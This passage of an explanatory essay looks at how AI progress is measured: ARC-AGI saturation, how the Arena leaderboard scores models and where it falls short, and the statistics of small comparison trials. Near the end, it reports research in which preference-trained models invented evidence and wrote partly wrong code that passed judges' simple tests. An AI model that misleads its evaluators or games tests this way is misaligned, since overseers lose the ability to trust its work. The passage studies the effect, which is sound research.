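Scores rose quickly. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025. A system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers reached 54%. The best score was 84.6% in February 2026, and in July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 90.4% for that model. The latest table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

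| Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.5 |
| December 2025 (single model) | 37.6% | −0.5 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.7 |
| November 2026 | 95.8% | 3.1 |

The score rose by 47 points in the about two months after December 2025, but by only 11 in the next nine. The ceiling at 100% explains some of this slowdown, as in the calculation at the start, but not all of it, because the log-odds also rose more slowly, by 2.2 in the first two months and 1.4 in the next nine. GPT-6.2 has only about five puzzles left to solve, so a few ambiguous ones would make a big difference. If the true ceiling were 97%, the log-odds gain since February would be 2.5 instead of 1.4. People have solved every puzzle, so none should be impossible, but some could still have a second reasonable answer.

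ARC-AGI-2 is now close to saturation. In October and November 2026, the five best new scores in ARC Prize's table ranged from 91.3% to 95.8%, which gives an index of 0.83. That is only slightly above the minimum of 0.71 for May 2025, when models could solve almost nothing. The index was high both when the test was too hard for models and when they had nearly solved it, so only the scores can distinguish the two cases. With α = 1, the recent index drops to 0.13, so the test may still separate the best model from the fifth-best.

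The older ARC-AGI-1 is more saturated. GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4 all score 98.5% on it, which gives an index of exactly 1 whatever the value of α. One would expect models from three developers to tie like this if the same small part of the test were faulty or unusually hard, but one can't tell which from the scores alone.

The third version followed the same course in about half a year. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into small game-like environments where they must discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both released in spring 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and by November GPT-6.2 had reached 100%.

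Not all of that progress came from better models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, while the other also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The 37-point difference is larger than the best model's score two months earlier, so anyone who compares scores over time has to check that the harness stayed the same.

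### Why low scores on writing tests are hard to interpret

Most of the 60 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or programming, and very few resemble ordinary chat. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the same index to benchmarks in four areas, including writing. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores, so they were saturated in the full sense. All but one of the writing benchmarks also had a high index, but the best score on most writing benchmarks was well below the maximum.

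Majumdar takes this as a sign that writing has a permanent ceiling below 100%. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

ceiling = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target answer before anyone has read the prompt, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If 64 answers are equally likely at first, the uncertainty is 6 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. If the prompt narrows them down to 8, it is 3 bits, and the ceiling is (6 − 3)/6, or 50%. More context can raise it, for example if a user says that a wedding speech is for her shy brother. But Majumdar argues that part of the uncertainty in creative writing depends on taste, and that no model can remove it.

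The mathematics limits how well a model can predict one particular answer, but not how good its own answer can be. If all 8 remaining speeches would delight the guests, a model that writes any of them has succeeded, although it had only a one-in-eight chance of matching the target. It could even write a better one. Majumdar allows for this in programming by counting every program that passes the tests as correct, but a writing test has no equivalent check.

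The scores fit both his explanation and stagnation. In May 2025, ARC-AGI-2 had a high index and a best score far below the maximum, and nine months later models solved more than four-fifths of it. The same could happen with writing. But each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle has a known answer, so any improvement in the models showed up in the score, whereas a better speech raises a model's score only if the judge recognises that it is better.

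## What blind human votes between two models measure

A wedding speech has no answer key, but the person who asked for it can say which of two versions they prefer. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has ranked chat models by such choices since 2023. It began as an academic project and now also sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

### From a prompt to a place on the leaderboard

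A visitor to Arena types any request. Two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes made after the names appear don't count, and the site draws new models after every vote.

Arena throws out some votes before it calculates scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters for prompts that many people repeat, for conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, and for visitors whose votes look arbitrary. The filter for repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes in July 2025. Arena also gives less weight to very common matchups. Since May 2026 it has counted some votes from people who came to chat with a single model, because the site turns a tenth of those chats into comparisons.

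The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one score. On Arena's scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. A program looks for the scores that make all the votes together as probable as possible. Only differences matter, so adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction.

| Lead (points) | Expected share of votes for the higher model |
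|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 34 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

These shares include ties. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted the votes from their own smaller arena in the same way, counting a tie or "both are bad" as half a win for each model. A vote that both answers are useless therefore has the same effect on the scores as a vote that both are excellent.

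The formula also multiplies odds along a chain of models. If A beats B in 60% of votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or in 69% of votes. This lets Arena compare models that were never paired in a vote, such as a new model and one it retired years ago.

### Why a scale without a top can still compress

A Bradley–Terry score has no ceiling. Any model that takes 64% of the votes against the current leader will score about 100 points above it, however high the leader's score is. But the scale measures only differences that voters notice. In the earlier invented example, the new model won 80% of the hard requests, which would put it 241 points ahead of the old model on those requests alone. Its overall win rate was 53%, which gives it a lead of 21 points. That lead would shrink to 10 points if voters could check only half of the hard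 answers.

Voters who see no difference pull the result towards 50%, whether they choose at random or call a tie. Ties are common, making up 35% of the votes between unrelated models analysed in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). A model that wins 60% of the decisive votes leads by 70 rating points if there are no ties, 45 if 35% of votes are ties, and 28 if 60% are.

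A tester can undo some of this compression by counting votes on difficult prompts separately. In November 2025, Arena introduced a ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that demanded the most reasoning and specific knowledge, and reported that this ranking separated models more sharply.

### How much the best score has risen

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. The formula predicts that the leader would win 51% of votes against the second model and 55% against the fifteenth. Chance can reorder models this close together. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, which made the ranking code public when the site was called LMArena, OpenAI's o3 led a version of ChatGPT-4o by one point, but each score had a margin of error of about 7 points.

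The published scores do not show how fast the top score has risen since 2024, because Arena has changed how it calculates them. The investor Tunguz wrote in a blog post, apparently from late 2024, that the best score had risen from 1,287 to 1,339 in four months. Today's best score is 188 points higher, but since May 2025 Arena has by default adjusted scores for the length and formatting of answers. It has also changed its filters and weights.

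Scores from the same day are comparable because Arena calculates them together. But for most models from 2024, its leaderboard page shows only a rank. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o is 236th, and GPT-5, the new model at the time of Altman's dinner, is 113th. Ranks are a poor measure of progress because a model drops a place whenever someone releases even a slightly better one.

Claude Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard in February 2026 and is still seventh, with 1,503 points. The six models above it are all newer. The best score has risen by 24 points in about nine months, so voters would choose today's leader over February's best model about 53% of the time. Anthropic's newer models score about the same as Opus 4.6, with Claude Opus 5.5, from September, at 1,507 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,502.

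Other tests showed large gains in those months. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than the models from the spring, but it isn't in Arena's top fifteen. From these scores, we can't tell whether Astra is no better at ordinary chat than the models ranked above it or gives better answers that voters don't recognise.

### Votes between two versions of one model

A developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one might simply subtract their scores. Bakshi and colleagues found that this understates the difference. They analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024, and sorted the pairs by how closely the two models were related. For each kind of relation they added a multiplier k to the formula:

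log-odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B),

with the scores in log-odds instead of Arena points. For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. A larger k means that votes are more lopsided than the two scores imply.

| Relation between the two models | Multiplier k | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
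| Other models from one developer | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. For example, Meta's larger Llama 3 model, 70B, beat the smaller one, 8B, in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against common opponents imply only 60.3%. On Arena's scale, 70B leads by 105 points in the direct votes and by 73 points in the results against common opponents.

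Voters also called ties more often between two versions of one model (44% of comparisons) than between unrelated models (35%). The multipliers in the table leave out ties, so they show that voters judge related pairs more decisively only when they pick a winner. Two versions often give nearly the same answer, and when they don't, voters tend to agree on which is better.

To explain this, Bakshi and colleagues use an old example from the theory of choice. Someone comparing two recordings of the same piece can ignore whether they like the piece and concentrate on the few details that differ. Likewise, if two versions of a chatbot both open every answer with a list, a voter who hates lists will rate both lower by the same amount. If one version is compared with an unrelated model instead, the same dislike could decide the vote and hide a small difference in quality.

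In mathematical terms, each answer's appeal is the model's score plus a random part that depends on the prompt and the voter. If the random parts of two related models have correlation ρ, and those of unrelated models have correlation ρ₀, then approximately

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

If unrelated models share nothing, so that ρ₀ is 0, a correlation of 0.47 between two versions gives 1/√0.53, or the observed 1.37.

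The answers offer some support, since pairs with similar wording or formatting produced more decisive votes, while similarity in meaning mattered less. But this is a correlation, and related models may also do well or badly on the same prompts or appeal to the same kinds of voter. In a separate experiment with language models as judges, adding a near-copy of one of two answers took votes mostly from the answer it copied. The effect was clear when all prompts were pooled, but within single prompts it was clear for only two of the four judges. Bakshi and colleagues regard the cause as unsettled.

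The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimate is based on 17 pairs of versions, and the multiplier for versions drops from 1.37 to 1.19 if ties count as half a win each, as they do on Arena. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the three multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Taken together, they differed from 1 by more than chance would explain, but hardly any did individually.

Relations between models barely affect the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for these relations moved no model by more than 8 points. The predicted odds between related models are off by more. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues had held out, these odds were on average about 9% too close to even, which turns a true 61% into a predicted 60%. Single pairs can be much further off. The scores implied a 55% chance that yi-large-preview would beat its sibling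 yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

A developer can avoid the problem by having people compare the new version directly with the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, a few hundred direct votes gave a more reliable answer than any number of votes against other models would. Adjusting the scores is less dependable, because a correction learned from older votes did not reliably improve predictions for newer models.

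None of this is likely to explain why the differences between Anthropic's recent models are small. Even a multiplier of 1.37 would widen the 4-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 to only about 5.5 points.

### What voters reward

RSI Arena shows what besides ability can affect votes. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI systems the same pretrained model from NVIDIA, and each system turned it into a chatbot. Visitors at a research conference and online then compared the ten chatbots blind, with NVIDIA's own chat version as a reference. The researchers also ran every model on 20 benchmarks.

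The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes in which the two answers differed in length. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. This doesn't prove that voters like length itself, because a longer answer to a serious question may have been more complete, and the lowest-rated model often gave very short answers, a fifth of them under 150 characters.

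Human ratings agreed with some benchmarks more than others. Huang and colleagues compared them using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Ratings not adjusted for style had a correlation of 0.73 with a summary of 12 benchmarks, but only 0.10 with problems from the AIME mathematics competition and −0.30 with problems from another contest, HMMT. With only ten models, a correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so the AIME and HMMT results don't show that mathematical ability is irrelevant to voters.

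One model had the best AIME score, 66.7% compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's version, but came eighth of ten with voters. Its maker had trained it to reason at length before answering. The arena limited the length of each answer, and the model sometimes used up that limit on reasoning that voters couldn't see, then gave a rushed answer.

After the first round, each of the ten AI systems received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models then did better with voters, relative to NVIDIA's version and adjusted for style, while benchmark scores hardly changed. The model with the very short answers gained the most. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508, and its gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. But another model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, so voters can reward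 something besides length that benchmarks don't measure.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical requests, rather than performance in long and consequential tasks. Their point about long tasks is fair, since most votes follow a short exchange and voters face no consequences for being wrong. But if they mean that votes don't reflect ability at all, they go too far, because the correlation of 0.73 is higher than chance would plausibly produce.

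### What style control removes

Arena tries to separate the appeal of an answer's form from the appeal of its content with a method called style control. It adds four terms to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = ln 10 × (s_A − s_B)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The four z values compare the answers' length and their numbers of list items, headings and passages in bold. Each starts as a relative difference,

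(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

where f_A and f_B are the two lengths or counts. If one answer has 600 tokens and the other 200, the difference in length is 400/800, or 0.5. The program then rescales these differences by how much they typically vary, and estimates from the votes how much each feature is worth. These estimates are the γ values. A model that wins only as often as its long answers would lead one to expect gets no extra points for those wins.

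In 2024 Arena estimated a coefficient γ of 0.249 for length. An answer one standard deviation above its opponent's in relative length therefore gained as much as from a lead of about 43 points. First and fifteenth place are now only 34 points apart, though γ may have changed since 2024.

In the first round of RSI Arena, style control cut the spread between the best and worst of the ten trained models from 365 points to 208. It also erased the 21-point lead that NVIDIA's version had over the best of the ten. Which result is right depends on the question. A developer choosing a model to release wants to know which answers people prefer as they are, while a researcher may want to know which they would prefer if both looked alike.

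In the second round, the same two competitors were again rated level after style control, but when Huang and colleagues had people compare them head to head, NVIDIA's version won 39 of 65 votes and lost 18. Some of those votes involved web search, which the ratings leave out, so the two results are not based on quite the same task.

The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and one answer adds a necessary warning. The warning makes the answer both better and longer, but the formula attributes part of its win to length. The four features also don't cover flattery, a confident tone or an invented detail that sounds right. In RSI Arena, models with longer answers still tended to rank higher after style control, with a correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.78 before. It is unknown whether the remaining correlation reflects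 quality or a bias that the formula doesn't correct.

The effect of a style feature also varies. Bold text helped in the first round of RSI Arena and made no difference in the second, while the estimate for length more than doubled. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, so it stopped using style control on the leaderboard for those answers while it studied the matter. A single set of γ values averages over recipes, contracts and computer code, for which good lengths can differ widely.

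### How developers can pick a lucky or well-fitted version

Developers test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best result gains partly from luck, because every score contains some chance error and the highest of many scores probably contains error in its favour. The developer also gains by selecting the version that best suits the tastes of Arena's voters.

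To measure how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising, as Arena pointed out in its reply. But these errors inflate the result when a developer submits many models and keeps only the highest score. With 27 identical copies and errors of this size, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

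The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but give inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports the 11-point figure. With 3,000 votes, about a third of them ties, a score has a typical chance error of about 5 points, and the highest of 50 such errors averages 2.25 times that, or 11 to 12 points.

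New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but a model that really does suit the tastes of Arena's voters will keep its advantage. LMArena argues that any lasting gain must come from a better model and that a good test should help developers find their best one. This assumes that the version voters like most is also the best in other respects. Singh's team tested two different candidates for release on Arena, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059, although internal tests had rated both highly.

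Llama 4 is the best-known case. Meta entered a version that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the example from *Arena-Rank*, that version scored 1,067 points, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,061. The public version of Llama 4 Maverick is now 260th on Arena's leaderboard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st. The example apparently did not use style control, which may account for some of the drop.

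Arena first replied to Singh and colleagues that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing because it ignored the main objection, that a developer can choose what to release after seeing dozens of scores. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) still limits the leaderboard to generally available models, so the scores of rejected versions stay private.

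Developers may also learn from the votes and prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their experiment, replacing 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the gain doesn't show how people would have voted. That limits what the experiment shows, but it doesn't rule out a similar effect on human votes.

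Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several members of Singh's team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and some had submitted models, as they disclose. Arena earns money from developers. Their disagreement over the size of the advantage matters at the top of the present leaderboard, where even 11 points would move a model from second place to first.

### How few votes can reverse two ranks

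Even if every developer behaves well, removing a few votes can change a close ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports this effect, and some arithmetic shows why it can happen. Arena (2026) scores the top two models in its software category at 1,549 and 1,548 points. Suppose each had 10,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents. A one-point lead would mean that the first model had won about 5,014 of its votes and the second 5,000. Removing 28 of the leader's wins, or 0.14% of the 20,000 votes, would make the two equal.

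Those 28 votes were chosen deliberately. If someone removed 28 votes at random, about half would be losses for the first model, and the order would probably stay the same. The calculation shows how much the ranking depends on a few votes being sound, which matters if some come from careless voters or from people who want to help a particular model. A 100-point lead would be much safer, because with the same number of votes the first model would have won about 1,400 more than the second.

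*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* suggests that Arena could also ask voters how confident they are and give more weight to confident votes. At present, a vote from someone who slightly preferred one recipe counts as much as a vote from a programmer who ran both answers and found that only one worked.

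## Why a short trial rarely shows which model is better

Arena has millions of votes, but someone deciding whether to pay for a new model usually has only their own impressions. Suppose an office manager spends an afternoon comparing a new chatbot with her old one. She gives both the same eleven requests, including a recipe, a summary of a long email and a polite refusal to a supplier. She prefers the new model's answer six times and the old one's five, so she concludes that little has changed.

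### Few prompts separate the models

She could easily have got this score even if the new model were much better at hard requests. In the earlier example, the new model wins 80% of the hard tenth of requests and half of the rest, so its overall win rate is 53%. Over eleven requests, it would win the majority only about 58% of the time, so her afternoon's trial is hardly more reliable than a coin toss. It would win the majority 73% of the time over 101 requests and 97% of the time over 1,001.

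On average, only about one of eleven requests is hard. There is a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that none are, and then she can't discover the improvement however carefully she reads.

She would do better to call a tie whenever two answers are equally good, because then only the hard requests would count. The new model would finish ahead 52% of the time and the old one 9% of the time, and they would tie the rest of the time. A lead for the new model would therefore be much stronger evidence that it is better than when she forces herself to choose, although the lead would usually rest on one or two requests. In practice she can't call ties perfectly, because two equally good answers are rarely identical and one often sounds a little nicer.

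People who know the models well have had the same difficulty. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, once joined a group looking for prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. In a post reprinted in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an "odd" model, question its price*, he recalled that such prompts existed but that clear examples were hard to find, because everything had become slightly better at once. He had the same impression of GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

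A reader who commented on *On GPT-4.5*, a review of that model, remembered the launch of GPT-4 differently. This reader recalled that early users found plenty of clear examples of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by searching in unusual places, such as trick questions and obscure facts. Anyone who wasn't searching might have thought the two models were similar. On either account, a few everyday requests were a poor way to see the difference, even between models that differed as much as these.

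### How many judgments a small difference needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the size of trial that a comparison needs. It depends on the preference margin δ, which is the win rate minus one half, so a win rate of 53% has a margin of 0.03. If two models are equally good, the win rate over n decisive judgments typically misses 50% by about 0.5/√n. By the usual 5% standard of significance, a tester accepts a difference only if the win rate is at least 1.96 times this error away from 50%. For the trial to cross that line nine times in ten (a power of 90%), the true win rate has to lie another 1.28 errors beyond it. This gives

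δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n,

n ≈ 2.63/δ².

| True win rate | Preference margin | Decisive judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 |
| 53% | 0.03 | 2,900 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 260 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 29 |

The office manager would need about 2,900 judgments on her usual mix of requests, but only about 30 on the hard requests alone. The easy requests cut the margin to a tenth, from 0.30 to 0.03, which raises the number of judgments needed a hundredfold. If she could reliably recognise the easy requests as ties, about 300 mixed requests would be enough, since 30 of them would be hard.

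Published reviews often rest on only a few comparisons. Tom's Guide's *I just tested ChatGPT-4.5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 7 prompts* based its verdict on those seven prompts. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap* describes showing two poems to three friends without naming the models. Two of the friends shared the reviewer's preference. If the friends had picked at random, at least two of the three would have agreed with the reviewer half the time.

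Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, using 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. Six pairs (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which requires about 506 judgments. Most of the others were easy to separate, and the median margin across all 34 pairs was 0.321, for which 26 judgments are enough. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which puts most comparisons in the difficult range. Lee attributes the large margins to selection, since pairs with a clear winner tended to collect more votes.

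Arena's current leaders are much harder to tell apart than those 34 pairs. The first-place model has an expected win rate of 55% against the fifteenth, so even comparing those two directly would take roughly a thousand decisive judgments.

Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means the trial was too small, not that the models are equally good. The office manager's trial is an extreme case. To meet the 5% standard, the new model had to win at least ten of the eleven requests, and a model with a true win rate of 53% would do that in about one trial in a hundred. Even a large trial that ends in a tie doesn't prove the models are equal. If two models split 1,000 votes evenly, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 53%, a range that includes the improvement in the example.

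Lee recommends planning a trial with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments, which gives a rough margin to put into the formula. This works when the difference is large. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, which suggests a full trial of 731 judgments. But that pilot result is compatible with a true win rate of about 42% to 70%. At 70%, the full trial would need only 66 judgments, and if the models are equal, no trial of any size will find a winner.

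The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, but all of the office manager's judgments share her taste. Lee calculates that if every pair of judgments in a trial had a correlation of just 0.001, no number of judgments would let a tester detect a 55% win rate with 90% power. A thousand votes from one person therefore can't establish what people in general prefer. That doesn't matter if the office manager only wants to know which model suits her.

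### When the judge cannot check the answer

On a hard request, the office manager also has to recognise the better answer. Suppose she asks for a spreadsheet formula that splits an annual fee by the number of days in each month. Both models reply with a formula and a confident explanation, but one formula is wrong in leap years. Unless she tests the formulas, she will probably pick the one whose explanation she finds clearer.

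If she has to guess on half of the hard requests, the new model's win rate on them falls to 65%, as calculated earlier. She then needs about 117 judgments instead of 30 on hard requests, and about 11,700 instead of 2,900 on the mix. These numbers assume that she guesses without bias. If she consistently favours a certain kind of wrong answer, more judgments will make her more confident in the wrong model.

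Crowd workers in an early blind test had trouble telling which model was better. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained freely available models on ChatGPT's answers, taken largely from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared these copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of academic knowledge, facts from Wikipedia and programming, the copies did no better than the same models had done before this training, and sometimes did worse.

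When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the best copy both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong, but a crowd worker without training in the subject had little chance of noticing the copy's errors.

The crowd workers correctly noticed that the copies had learned to stay on task, whereas the original models often failed to follow instructions. They also gave higher ratings to copies built on larger, more capable models. But their ratings soon stopped rising as Gudibande and colleagues trained the copies on more of ChatGPT's answers, and the ratings did not reveal that the copies' knowledge had not improved.

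*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training can widen the gap between what looks right and what is right. People judged a model's answers from before and after this training, without being told which version had written them. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

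| Task | Rise in approval after training (points) | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, training reward based on Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, training reward based on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In all three cases, the judges approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, although the share of correct answers barely rose. In the second case, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. On questions that both versions answered wrongly, they accepted 41.0% of the original model's answers and 65.1% of the trained model's. The trained model had learned to select or invent evidence for its choice. In programming, it wrote code that was less readable and partly wrong but passed the simple tests judges tended to write.

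These results apply best to judges in a hurry, since nobody can read a text of several thousand words properly in three minutes. The models were also old and had only about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages can't be applied to current chatbots. In the programming task, the training reward came from tests rather than human choices. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests, because they had found that people usually check only a few simple cases.

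The office manager is in a hurry too. The correct answers in the reading task came from people without a time limit, so more time might have prevented many of the errors. Expertise helps if it lets a judge see a mistake that others would miss, but it doesn't settle every comparison. Two EuroExec judges, for example, disagreed sharply about the same memo.

### When the difference appears after the first reply

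A judge who checks every answer can still miss an improvement if she stops after one exchange. At work, the office manager often starts with a vague request and adds details when she sees what is missing. In her trial, she read only one answer to each request, so she didn't test how well the models used details added later.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated such conversations with 15 models and six kinds of task. The models did worse when they got the details over several turns than when they got the complete request at the start. The average drop was 39% according to the abstract and 35% according to a figure caption. Models often guessed the missing details, attempted a full solution too early and then stuck to it.

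The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but their reliability fell more. The study measured reliability by the gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same conversation. A user who tries a conversation once sees only one attempt. If a model succeeds in 60% of attempts, four users in ten will see it fail and may conclude that it can't do the task.

The simulated users may have made the problem look worse than it is, since a real person can point out a wrong assumption or start again in a new chat. But Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that, as of May 2026, even the strongest models still performed worse over several turns than in a single turn. They trained small models to close this gap, with each model acting as its own teacher. The teacher saw all the details at once, while the student received them over several turns and learned to answer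 as the teacher did. After training, the models achieved 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance in longer conversations, and their single-turn ability was largely unchanged.

A developer could therefore make a model much better at conversation without improving its first answers. Suppose an old model and a new one both solve 80% of tasks when they receive a complete request. When the details arrive one by one, the old model loses 39% of its performance and solves 49% of tasks, while the new one loses 5% and solves 76%. In a trial with complete requests, they would look equally good however many judgments a tester collected. In a trial where details arrive one by one, the new model would win 77% of the decisive comparisons if the two models' failures were unrelated. By Lee's formula, the tester would then need about 36 decisive comparisons, or roughly 70 conversations including ties.

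Long tasks can magnify small differences in a similar way. Suppose one model completes 98% of steps correctly and another 99%, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. A tester who judged single steps would need to compare about 3,100 of them to tell the models apart. On 100-step tasks, the models would succeed 13% and 37% of the time, so the tester would need only about 80 tasks. The models would do more work in total, but the tester would have far fewer results to check. Real models sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so the true numbers would differ.

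A model that people enjoy talking to may not do well on long tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* collects enthusiastic reactions from people who had long conversations with that model, including one that lasted two days. But it also notes that the research organisation METR ranked the model below OpenAI's o1 on time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

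### Karpathy's blind poll on GPT-4.5

Karpathy tested whether other people would notice the improvement in GPT-4.5. On the day OpenAI released it, he posted five humorous prompts on X, each with one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-4.5. Readers voted for the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. *GPT-4.5* (2025), an article on Investing.com, gives the results.

| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
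|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4, which gives a humorous reply | 56% |
| A stand-up routine that criticises OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre that blends cyberpunk, magic and ancient mythology | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic retired search engine | 35% |
| A to-do list for a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

GPT-4.5 lost on four of the five prompts and got an average of 41% of the votes. This surprised Karpathy, who thought its tone, rhythm and creativity were better. Some of his readers blamed the voters' taste. Mowshowitz was sympathetic but thought this explanation risked being circular, because good taste may turn out to mean whatever people with good taste prefer. He had agreed with the majority on all but one prompt, though he thought several of the pairs were bad. A commenter on *On GPT-4.5* thought the most obvious thing about the paired answers was how similar they were.

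The article doesn't give the number of votes, but even a million voters would have judged the same five pairs of answers. A large vote can establish which of two jokes people prefer, but either model might have written a better joke on a second attempt, so the vote can't establish which model writes better jokes. If the two models were equally good at such prompts, there would still be a 37.5% chance that one of them won at least four of the five comparisons.

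OpenAI's own testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports win rates of 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% in three sets of queries. The highest was for professional queries, according to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI had an interest in a good result and didn't publish the number of testers or queries. By Lee's formula, it would have needed about 540 decisive judgments to detect a win rate of 57% and about 150 to detect one of 63.2%.

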